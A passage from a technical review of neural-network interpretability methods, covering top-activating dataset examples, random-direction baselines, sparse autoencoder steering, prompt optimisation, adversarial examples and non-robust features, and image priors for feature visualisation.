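Over 148 concepts, the first type of classifier was right 81 per cent of the time on average. The second type, trained without any examples of the concept, was right 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (identical directions would give 1). For comparison, the cosine between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

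A direction that isn't specific to horses could therefore have many horses among its top images. But the false positives for "horse" may include animals that look like horses, so the 74 per cent probably reflects shared appearance as well as shared surroundings. These directions also came from training a classifier on labelled photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how often the network's own units respond to correlates.

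### Coherent images for random directions

Even when the top images share an obvious theme, the theme may provide little information about the particular unit. Szegedy and colleagues showed this in 2013, in the paper that also introduced adversarial examples, by comparing individual units with random directions in the same layer. A random direction assigns a random weight to every unit in the layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. Training does not give such a direction a meaning.

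Szegedy and colleagues first searched the test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a small convolutional network. The digits that most activated a single unit shared a feature, such as a rounded lower stroke or a straight diagonal one. The top digits for random directions in activation space were just as consistent, with one direction apparently favouring a loop at the lower left. They found the same result with AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, on images it had not seen in training. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains most of the meaning, and that individual units have no special status.

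They judged the similarity by eye, without independent raters or a numerical measure. Still, a simple geometric example shows why their result is plausible. Suppose a layer has only two units, and its activations for 4,000 images form four clusters of 1,000 similar images each. The clusters lie to the east, north, west and south of the centre, at a distance of 10, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

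A direction 30 degrees north of east gives the eastern cluster an average activation of 8.7 and the northern cluster an average of 5. Its top ten images will all come from the eastern cluster, so they will look alike. Roughly nine in ten randomly chosen directions will also have a top ten from a single cluster, because only directions almost exactly between two clusters produce a mixture. So in a layer that places similar images close together, most directions will have coherent top images whether or not the network uses those directions.

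The top images still show what activates the direction most. Their common theme does not establish that the network has a dedicated detector for that theme, or that the direction responds to nothing else, since the northern cluster also activates it substantially.

Researchers still disagree about whether individual neurons have a special status. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite studies that found individual neurons often correlated with recognisable concepts, and later work that argued the answer depends on the network's architecture. Coherent top images cannot settle the dispute because they appear whether or not individual neurons have a special status.

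### One neuron, several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, repeated the comparison with better controls and found a further problem. They ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia and sentences from online novels. For each sentence they recorded 768 numbers from the final layer, which together summarise the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

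The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron described events and began with a date. In the novels, they included descriptions of characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who searched only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped searching.

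To check whether this neuron was an exception, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions and 4 of 29 random selections. Top sentences therefore do share patterns, but about as often for random directions as for neurons. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

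Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction differ between datasets. A linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy from the activations alone. Another is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, as in the example with four clusters. Top sentences that shared a recognisable pattern tended to lie closer to one another in the full space than those that didn't. The third is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another 1.6.

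When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. The weaker set looks just as much like "the meaning of the neuron", although its sentences activate the neuron well below its maximum. Reporting the activation next to each example would show the difference, but only if the researcher has searched more than one dataset.

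Unusual sentences are also overrepresented at the top of the ranking. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others took 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons. But removing these outliers did not remove the illusion.

Some neurons were consistently related to certain words. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so these neurons encode something stable, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to find it.

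Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one language model, mostly its final layer, and left image networks to future work. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. For images, this would mean checking whether a unit that appears to detect wing shape in a dataset of birds still does so in a dataset of street scenes.

### Showing weaker activations

A list of top images omits most of a unit's behaviour, and any cut-off also introduces boundary bias and threshold instability. The list can show that the unit's strongest activations occur on dogs, but not whether the unit responds to most dogs. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found a large difference between these two properties. They used Broden, a dataset of more than 60,000 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, often by outlining the exact pixels. For each outlined concept, they found the AlexNet channel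 whose top 0.5 per cent of activations best matched the outlines.

Researchers scored each image by the area shared by a channel's strongest activations and the outline of the concept, divided by the total area the two covered. Many images that contained the concept scored zero, often because no activation in the image reached the top 0.5 per cent. Even the best channel for dogs did not consistently respond strongly to them. The top images also did not show that some channels serve several concepts. One channel appeared to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

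Fong and Vedaldi proposed showing one example from each tenth of the distribution of non-zero scores, from the worst match to the best. When they did this for "dog" and "airplane", the regions picked out by the best single channel were hard to interpret except in the higher tenths. A weighted combination of channels gave informative regions for most of the examples, including the lowest. They ranked examples by overlap with a labelled object, which requires object outlines. Sampling across the range of activations needs no labels and tests an interpretation in much the same way. If a unit detects fur, a moderate activation should correspond to less fur or something similar to fur.

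Sparse autoencoder features need a slightly different approach because they are inactive on most images. Gu and colleagues, for instance, excluded any feature that was active on more than 0.1 per cent of images. For the remaining features, at least nine tenths of the images in a full ranking would have zero activation. A useful sample therefore has to concentrate on images that activate the feature and similar images that do not.

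Their experiment tested how much such comparisons help. They sampled 1,000 features from autoencoders trained on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each feature, they chose five pairs of images that the model represented similarly but that activated the feature to very different degrees. They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about the feature and asked it which image in each pair activated the feature more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50. NABirds and CUB are datasets of bird species, and Cars is a dataset of car models.

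| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and weakly activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Top images alone gave useful information, but much less on birds and cars than on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Bird species differ in small details that tend to occur together, so one would expect correlates to cause the most trouble there. Weakly activating images added about 6 or 7 percentage points on birds and cars and about 2 on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 followed the same pattern, with slightly smaller gains on cars and ImageNet. The evaluator was a language model and the pairs were deliberately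 difficult, so the percentages do not show how well people would predict activations on ordinary photographs.

Gu and colleagues made the edited images by increasing or reducing a feature's activation in the parts of an image where it was strongest, then using a decoder to turn the altered representation back into a picture. The images that activated one feature most strongly and those that activated it weakly suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the bird's pose or with flight. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail became whiter, so pose and flight were no longer needed to explain the feature.

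On average, the edits contributed less than the weakly activating photographs. Adding the edits to the other two kinds of image improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The edits changed the target feature in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. A better decoder might make them more informative, so the small gain is not a reliable estimate of what they could add.

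### Top examples and the effect of intervening

In language models, researchers often test a label by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations and seeing how the output changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports cases in which steering did not have the effect that the top examples suggested. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was most active on text in which an AI disclaims having feelings or opinions. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have made them more frequent, but at a high setting they disappeared entirely. At half that setting, the model often switched to a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only a minority of these answers were fully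 coherent.

The researchers found a similar switch in a feature of another model, Gemma 2 2B, but it's unclear how common such cases are. They found no further coherent switches in a planned test of 50 Qwen features, which they attribute to steering degrading the text before it was strong enough to change the style. The setting that produced the philosophical voice added a vector about a third as long as the model's typical activations. An addition this large may put the model in a state that no real text produces. If so, the top examples could accurately reflect the feature's ordinary use but still not predict the effect of steering.

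Other work supports this conclusion. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier findings that a feature whose label fits its inputs well rarely has a matching effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that searching by activations can miss features that have the desired effect. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), no earlier method could identify reliable steering features without trying the intervention.

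These failures do not favour optimisation over dataset search, because neither method tests what later layers do with an activation.

### Optimised prompts compared with dataset search

*ADAPT*, published in February 2026, compares dataset search with optimisation for text. One of its arguments for optimisation is that a search cannot separate correlated properties. If a topic appears in a dataset in only one language, for example, a search cannot show whether a feature responds to the topic or the language. The paper's algorithm grows several prompts word by word, keeping those that activate the feature most, and then replaces individual words. Candidate replacements come from both the gradient and the language model's own predictions.

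The researchers tested the method on 486 sparse autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, comparing activations with that of the best dataset example. Their prompts activated 70.4 per cent of the features more strongly than those of GCG, an optimisation method borrowed from attacks on chatbots. GCG tends to get stuck at local maxima. When the researchers ran it repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically spanned a range of a fifth of the dataset maximum.

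Three raters, one of them an author, then judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 to 5. Prompts from ADAPT scored significantly higher than those from GCG. For GCG, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Many GCG prompts look like gibberish, but those with higher activation than the best dataset example were mostly interpretable, so searching beyond natural text did not generally produce meaningless results in this setting.

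Dataset search still takes much less compute than optimisation for surveying many features. Each optimisation took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so optimising for all of the roughly 16,000 features in a single layer would take about two weeks, whereas one pass through a dataset covers them all. Optimisation is more practical for a single direction or an unusual combination of features.

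The ratings don't establish which method explains a feature better, because the raters used dataset examples as the standard. A prompt received 5 if its pattern was obvious and matched those examples, but 4 if the pattern was clear and differed in some respect, such as the language. A prompt in another language that still activates the feature could help show whether the feature responds to topic or language. Such evidence is one of the main benefits claimed for optimisation, but the scale gives it a lower score.

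## Evidence from small perturbations and robustly trained networks

The strongest optimised prompts for language models were mostly readable, but plain gradient ascent on an image's pixels usually produces something like static, whether the search is limited to small perturbations or covers all pixel arrays. Researchers disagree about whether such a picture is a failed explanation or an accurate one that people cannot interpret.

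### Why the search finds noise

Near a given image, a unit behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, so many tiny changes add up if each follows the sign of its weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all n weights are equally large, the aligned change has √n times the effect of a typical random one, or 388 times for an image of 150,528 values.

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), Elliott, Law and Russell combined this argument, which they credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, with a second one about network depth. Each layer can amplify certain changes, and the amplifications multiply. If each of 19 layers made a change 1.5 times as large, the change would be about 2,200 times as large at the output. Gradient ascent favours the changes that the layers amplify most.

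The pictures look like static because the gradient often has opposite signs at neighbouring pixels, so the search brightens one pixel and darkens the next. This alternation is faint in photographs, so a unit can have large weights on it without much effect on the unit's activation for real images. In a perturbation ball, those weights make the alternation dominate the result, as the third pixel did in the three-pixel example.

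### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Szegedy and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2013. They searched for the smallest change r that made a classifier assign the image x + r to a chosen class, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This is closely related to activation maximisation in a perturbation ball, which fixes the distance and maximises the class output.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding an adversarial example for every image tried, in every network studied. Small changes to photographs of other things made AlexNet classify them as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the typical pixel change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as strong made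 the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier got 51 per cent of them right.

Unlike searches over small perturbations, the searches in *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) did not have to stay near a photograph. They produced *fooling images*, which people could not recognise but networks classified with high confidence.

Both problems also occur in later networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) still describes adversarial examples as a feature of essentially all neural networks.

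### Artefacts, or something the network relies on

These patterns can be read as artefacts. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. If no camera produces such an image, the unit's response to it does not matter in ordinary use, and a prior that removes the noise removes nothing relevant to that use.

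The opposite reading is that the noise is part of what the network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label. To the classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural than an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. They argue that priors intended to make explanations readable hide such patterns, so an explanation cannot be both readable and faithful as long as the network relies on these patterns.

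Szegedy and colleagues already had some evidence against the simplest form of the artefact view, that the patterns are accidents of one training run. Such accidents should have little effect on other networks, but digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3 per cent error rate in another with fewer units per layer. Larger random noise caused no errors in that second network. Adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on the other half of the training data, although in most cases far less often than they fooled the original network.

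### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it correlates with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst possible change to each image within a perturbation ball. A *non-robust feature* is useful, but such an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label.

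An example with two measurements shows why a good classifier would use one. Let c be a coarse property of an image that averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let d be a fine detail that averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both follow a Gaussian distribution and vary independently. Ilyas and colleagues show that the best classifier for Gaussian data multiplies the class average by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which here gives the score

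s = c + 100·d

Each measurement contributes 1 to the average score of the first class, so the classifier relies on both equally. Either alone would classify 84 per cent of images correctly, and together they reach 92 per cent. However, changing d by only 0.04 reverses the average score from 2 to −2, while c would have to change by 4 to do the same. The best perturbation in an L2 ball therefore consists almost entirely of a change in d. The resulting picture shows something the classifier does use, but makes its share look much larger than it is.

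### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only faint perturbations linked the images to their labels:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "frog".
2. Search a small L2 ball around the photograph for an image that an ordinary network classifies as a frog.
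3. Label the result "frog", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals. When they chose the new class at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data and 10 per cent for guessing. On the animal groups, the figure was 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent after training on the original data.

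The perturbations may have added a little visible evidence of the new class. To address this, a second version of the experiment changes the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog is labelled as a frog. Visible content then predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new networks scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the animal groups, so they must have learned something about real frogs from changes that people can't see.

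Another experiment removed features instead. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, the researchers took an unrelated photograph and altered it until the penultimate layer of a chosen network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the original. They gave the altered image the original's label. The new images should contain mainly robust features if the chosen network had learned to resist perturbations, and non-robust features as well if it was an ordinary network. The researchers then trained new classifiers normally on each set of images.

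| Training data and method | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 |
| Original images, robust training | 90.83 | 82.48 |
| Images matched to an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68 | 0.82 |
| Images matched to a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40 | 48.20 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack from 4.49 to 48.20 per cent. The fragility therefore comes at least partly from patterns in the data, and ordinary training does not produce it on every dataset.

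Dataset searches can fail to reveal a faint pattern that accompanies a class in real photographs, because the pattern can contribute to the activation of every top example without being visible to people who look at them. A search in a perturbation ball can expose the pattern.

But these experiments do not show that every noisy maximum is informative. They tested thousands of perturbations of class outputs together, so any one perturbation could mix a useful pattern with much that is useless. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", which are specific to one set of weights and involve no predictive feature of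 the data. A researcher could test whether a noisy image affects independently trained networks, since non-robust features should often transfer and adversarial bugs should not.

### Faint patterns as parts of visible ones

A useful faint pattern could be a quirk of the dataset, such as a trace of the camera that took most of the frog photographs, or a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a frog's skin. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether patterns of the second kind exist. They trained networks on mislabelled images like those described above, so that the networks could learn only from non-robust features. They then tested them on images constructed from the responses of a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the class.

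If faint and visible patterns were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. On the nine animal groups, where chance is about 11 per cent, networks trained with random labels scored 24 to 31 per cent. Networks trained with the fixed relabelling rule scored 22 to 24 per cent, although visible features now led them to the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, networks scored 21 to 23 per cent with random labels and 11 to 14 per cent with the fixed rule.

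The networks had therefore learned faint patterns that are entangled with visible ones. The effect under the stricter test on CIFAR-10 is small, and the method only approximately removes non-robust features from the test images, so faint quirks of the data may well matter too. Still, a noise-like perturbation may come from a unit that responds to ordinary parts of an object. The search alters only the details where a small change raises the activation most, and people can't recognise those details without the rest of the object.

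Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, also found meaning in non-robust features. They measured how much random noise they could add to each channel in a late layer before the network's prediction worsened, then visualised the noise-tolerant and noise-sensitive channels separately. Both sets produced recognisable pictures, and those from the sensitive channels resembled the class the network had wrongly assigned to the adversarial example.

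The division of channels into tolerant and sensitive sets needs caution because it uses each image's correct label. In one network, the tolerant channels alone classified 99.87 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 79.73 per cent for all the channels. This suggests that the selection leaked information about the label. The networks were also trained robustly, so their sensitive channels may differ from those of ordinary networks.

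### Superposition

Recent work offers a different explanation, based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), this is normal in modern networks. ResNet-18, for example, calculates scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

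If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The second term, interference, is usually small for natural images because few features are active at once. Suppose 1,000 other features each have an overlap vᵢ·vⱼ of 0.05 with the target. A photograph in which ten of them are active at strength 1 adds 0.5 to the reading. A perturbation that raises all 1,000 by 0.05 adds 2.5, as much as the target feature would add at 2.5 times its full strength. The small contributions add up, as in the earlier argument about pixels.

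*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports three experiments on the link between superposition and robustness, using small artificial models and ResNet-18. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

Superposition partly supports the artefact reading. An image that excites a unit through hundreds of weak overlaps combines features in a way that natural images never do, so it is a poor guide to the unit's ordinary use. The overlaps are still a real property of the network, and the image correctly shows that the unit responds to them. Superposition is also compatible with non-robust features, but interference could explain the experiments with wrong labels only if separately trained networks had similar overlaps and those overlaps were related to the real classes.

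### Networks trained to resist perturbations

If sensitivity to faint patterns makes the pictures unreadable, training a network to ignore those patterns should make them clearer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this idea. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of the classifier's error. Robust training minimises the average of the worst loss in a ball around each training image:

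min over θ of E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε ]

The algorithm takes seven steps of gradient ascent to find a harmful perturbation for each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The researchers used a radius of 3, which would change each value by only about 0.008 if spread evenly over 150,528 values.

They then maximised units in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 by plain gradient ascent, with no prior. Their nominal search radius was 1,000, but two valid input images can be at most 388 apart, so the radius did not limit the search. In the ordinary network, the results often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. In the robust network, recognisable patterns appeared, and each unit produced the same kind of pattern whether the search started from different photographs or from noise.

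These patterns also matched the photographs that activated the units most. For two randomly chosen units, the researchers show the synthetic image beside the three test photographs with the highest activations. They judged the match by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the domains agree. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same contrast between noise-like pictures from ordinary training and recognisable ones from robust training, even when it used only one step of gradient ascent to find each perturbation.

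The classifier with a coarse property c and a fine detail d shows why the gap between domains narrows. For Gaussian data, Ilyas and colleagues derive a formula for the covariance that robust training learns, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Where the measurements are independent, a true variance v becomes

v/2 + t + √(t·v + v²/4)

where t grows with the radius of the ball. With t = 0.1, the variance of c rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of d from 0.0001 to 0.103. The weights, previously 1 and 100, become 0.84 and 0.097. The best perturbation now changes c nearly nine times as much as d, so it follows the large differences that are visible in real images. The classifier's accuracy falls from 92 to 84 per cent because it has almost stopped using d.

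This formula is for a very simple classifier, and robust training of a deep network only directly limits its behaviour close to the training images. Engstrom and colleagues found benefits much further from those images. In one test, they altered a photograph until the penultimate layer responded almost as it did to a different photograph. Barely visible changes were enough in ordinary networks, but the robust network required changes much larger than the radius used in training, and the result looked like the second photograph.

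### Whether the pictures explain the original network

Readable pictures from a robust network do not explain an ordinary one, because robust training changes the weights and a unit in the same position may compute something different. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust training also removes the features that made the original network hard to interpret. Using the robust network as a stand-in would then hide patterns that the original network relies on, which is the same fault they see in priors.

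On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.13 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.90 per cent for the robust one. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0.13 per cent and the robust network's to 35.16 per cent. On the nine animal groups, the gap on unaltered photographs was smaller, with 98.01 per cent for the ordinary network and 92.39 per cent for the robust one.

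The objection does not apply if people will use the robust network itself, because its pictures then describe the right network. Plain maximisation also avoids having to separate the network's contribution to those pictures from that of a prior. Engstrom and colleagues call robust training itself a prior, but it affects what the network learns, not how a researcher later displays it. If a network is already in use, retraining it would produce a different network, so any improvement in the pictures has to come from the search.

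### Measuring distance inside the network

One option is to change how the search measures distance. An L2 ball treats a faint change spread over the whole image as small. Elliott and colleagues instead defined a *perceptual ball*, which also limits how much the responses of the network's intermediate layers may change. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′·Σ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x is the original photograph and x′ is the altered one. M is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, and T is a negative target for M, so reaching it changes the classification. Cₗ is the response of layer l, and the sum covers the chosen layers. The middle term steers the search away from changes that the layers greatly amplify.

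Elliott and colleagues found that the changes then concentrated on objects instead of spreading over the background. One test counted a success when the most altered point fell on a named object. Adding the perceptual term raised the success rate from 81.2 to 85.1 per cent, and from 62.9 to 69.0 per cent on a harder subset with small objects and distracting classes.

The changes remained imperceptible, so the researchers had to map how much each pixel had changed. These maps show where the classifier is sensitive, but not what property it responds to there. The word "perceptual" can mislead, because the distance comes from the classifier's own layers, not from human judgements. Because the changes were still invisible, Elliott and colleagues conclude that amplification through the layers is only part of the cause, and that the accumulation of small changes over many pixels still matters.

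### Amplifying what is already in a photograph

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, wanted visible changes without retraining the network. Their method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h is the response of an early layer. At each step, the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images, and it optimises frequency components instead of pixels, a technique that belongs with the priors.

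Hamblin and colleagues use a simple example to show why pixel distance is unsuitable. They compare a dark grey image, a slightly lighter one, and one with stripes of the two shades. If the shades are 0.4 and 0.5 and each image has n pixels, the plain images are 0.1·√n apart, but the striped image is about 0.07·√n from each of them. Pixel distance therefore places the striped image between the other two, though a person would see it as the odd one out. As a result, a penalty on pixel distance allows faint patterns everywhere, and they found such patterns across the backgrounds of their images. In an early layer, which responds to edges, the striped image is far from both plain ones. Penalising distance in that layer confined the changes mostly to relevant objects, while penalising it in a late layer allowed distortions across the image.

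The results can help explain particular mistakes. For example, one network classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating the truck output made a wrinkled curtain in the photograph look like the side of a truck, which suggests that the curtain caused the error.

The starting photograph can also create a false impression. Hamblin and colleagues altered a photograph of an iguana to accentuate the class outputs it suppressed most, and features of a school bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already excites a unit as much as possible would not change. They therefore recommend using a separate method to find which parts of the original image contributed to the activation, and showing the changes only there. The explanation then also depends on that method's accuracy.

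They also checked whether the network processes the altered images like real ones. For 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, they correlated each layer's responses to the altered images with its responses to photographs of the same class. These correlations were higher than those among the photographs, while those for conventional synthetic images were much lower. This is good evidence that the altered images do not activate the class outputs through entirely unnatural intermediate responses. It does not show that they are more natural than photographs, because exaggerating the features a class shares would also raise the correlations.

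Hamblin and colleagues asked 298 participants which of two photographs would activate a unit more, after showing them an explanation of a third photograph similar to both. Accuracy averaged 58.4 per cent with accentuated images, 55.9 with the unit's top dataset example and 50.3 with no explanation. The researchers report a significant advantage for accentuation, but the standard error of each average was about 5 points, twice the difference between the two kinds of image. They also deliberately chose photographs that the network represented very differently from the top example, which put that example at a disadvantage.

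## Methods that steer optimisation towards natural images

Unlike feature accentuation, most methods start from random pixels and rely on a prior to make their pictures recognisable. These priors range from weak ones, which only discourage noise, to strong ones, which restrict the search to few images. Olah and colleagues point out that, with a good enough model of real images, optimisation becomes similar to searching a dataset. The pictures can then again include features that merely correlate with what causes the activation, which optimisation was meant to remove.

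### Penalties on pixels

The simplest priors subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation. Each step of gradient ascent becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

where ε₁ and ε₂ control how strongly the activation and the penalty affect the image. An L2 penalty discourages extreme pixel values, but it treats a smooth image and a noisy one of the same norm alike. A total variation penalty distinguishes them, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

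A smoothness penalty can be defined as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 100 pixels, a smooth change from black (0) to white (1) gives a penalty of about 0.01. Faint stripes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.99, nearly 100 times as much. But a single sharp edge between black and white gives 1, so a penalty strong enough to remove the stripes also discourages real edges. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) make this objection to smoothness penalties and to methods that blur the image at every step. Some researchers blur the gradient instead, which lets fine detail appear if the gradient consistently points towards it.

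In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show how such penalties change the image produced for one unit, the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. Without a prior, the search produced a noise-like image that the network classified as a bell pepper. With penalties on extreme or uneven pixels, the search tended to produce several fragments of pepper scattered across the image. The fragments could mean that the network had learned only local details, such as shiny green skin. They could also be a product of the search, since adding another patch of skin is easier than assembling a whole pepper.

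### Random transformations and Fourier coordinates

Another way to discourage noise is to require an image that still activates the unit after small movements. The search then maximises the average activation over random transformations τ:

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))]

Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

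For a unit that is a weighted sum of pixels, averaging over shifts has the same effect as blurring the image. If all horizontal shifts from −16 to 16 pixels are equally likely, vertical stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep only 3 per cent of their effect on the unit, while stripes that repeat every 200 pixels keep about 96 per cent. Units deep in a network can respond to a fine texture wherever it lies, and such a texture may survive the shifts, so the transformations mainly remove detail that works only in one exact position.

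Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform F describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The search adjusts a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and converts them into an image:

x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and s is larger for low frequencies, which are strongest in photographs. A step in these coordinates changes each wave by s² times its gradient. If s² matches the variance of each wave in photographs, the image moves approximately along Σg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, instead of along the gradient g. The approximation treats the correlation between two pixels as depending only on their relative position, so it captures the smoothness of photographs but not links between particular objects, such as birds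 and branches.

Every pixel array is still possible after this change of coordinates, so the change alters the route of the search but not its domain. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also changes where the search ends. The result kept improving when they ran many more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. However, Fourier coordinates also seemed to reduce noise when the researchers switched off every other prior.

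### Fixing the strength of each frequency

Fel and colleagues found that Fourier coordinates no longer controlled the noise in newer networks. They used the method on every class output of a vision transformer and found far more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave and optimises only the phases:

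φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))]

where r is the average magnitude of each wave over a set of photographs such as ImageNet. They chose to vary the phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude when recognising objects. The method needs only two kinds of random transformation, cropping and added noise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats their claim that MACO was the first method to produce such pictures for large modern networks without a learned image model.

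A linear unit shows what this constraint preserves. Let mₖ and ψₖ be the magnitude and phase of wave k in the unit's weights. Apart from a constant factor, the activation is

Σ mₖ·rₖ·cos(φₖ − ψₖ), summed over all waves k

This is highest when every φₖ equals ψₖ. The best image therefore has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of an average photograph, and it does not depend on the values mₖ. A unit that responds mostly to fine stripes and one that responds mostly to broad shading would have the same best image if their weights had the same phases.

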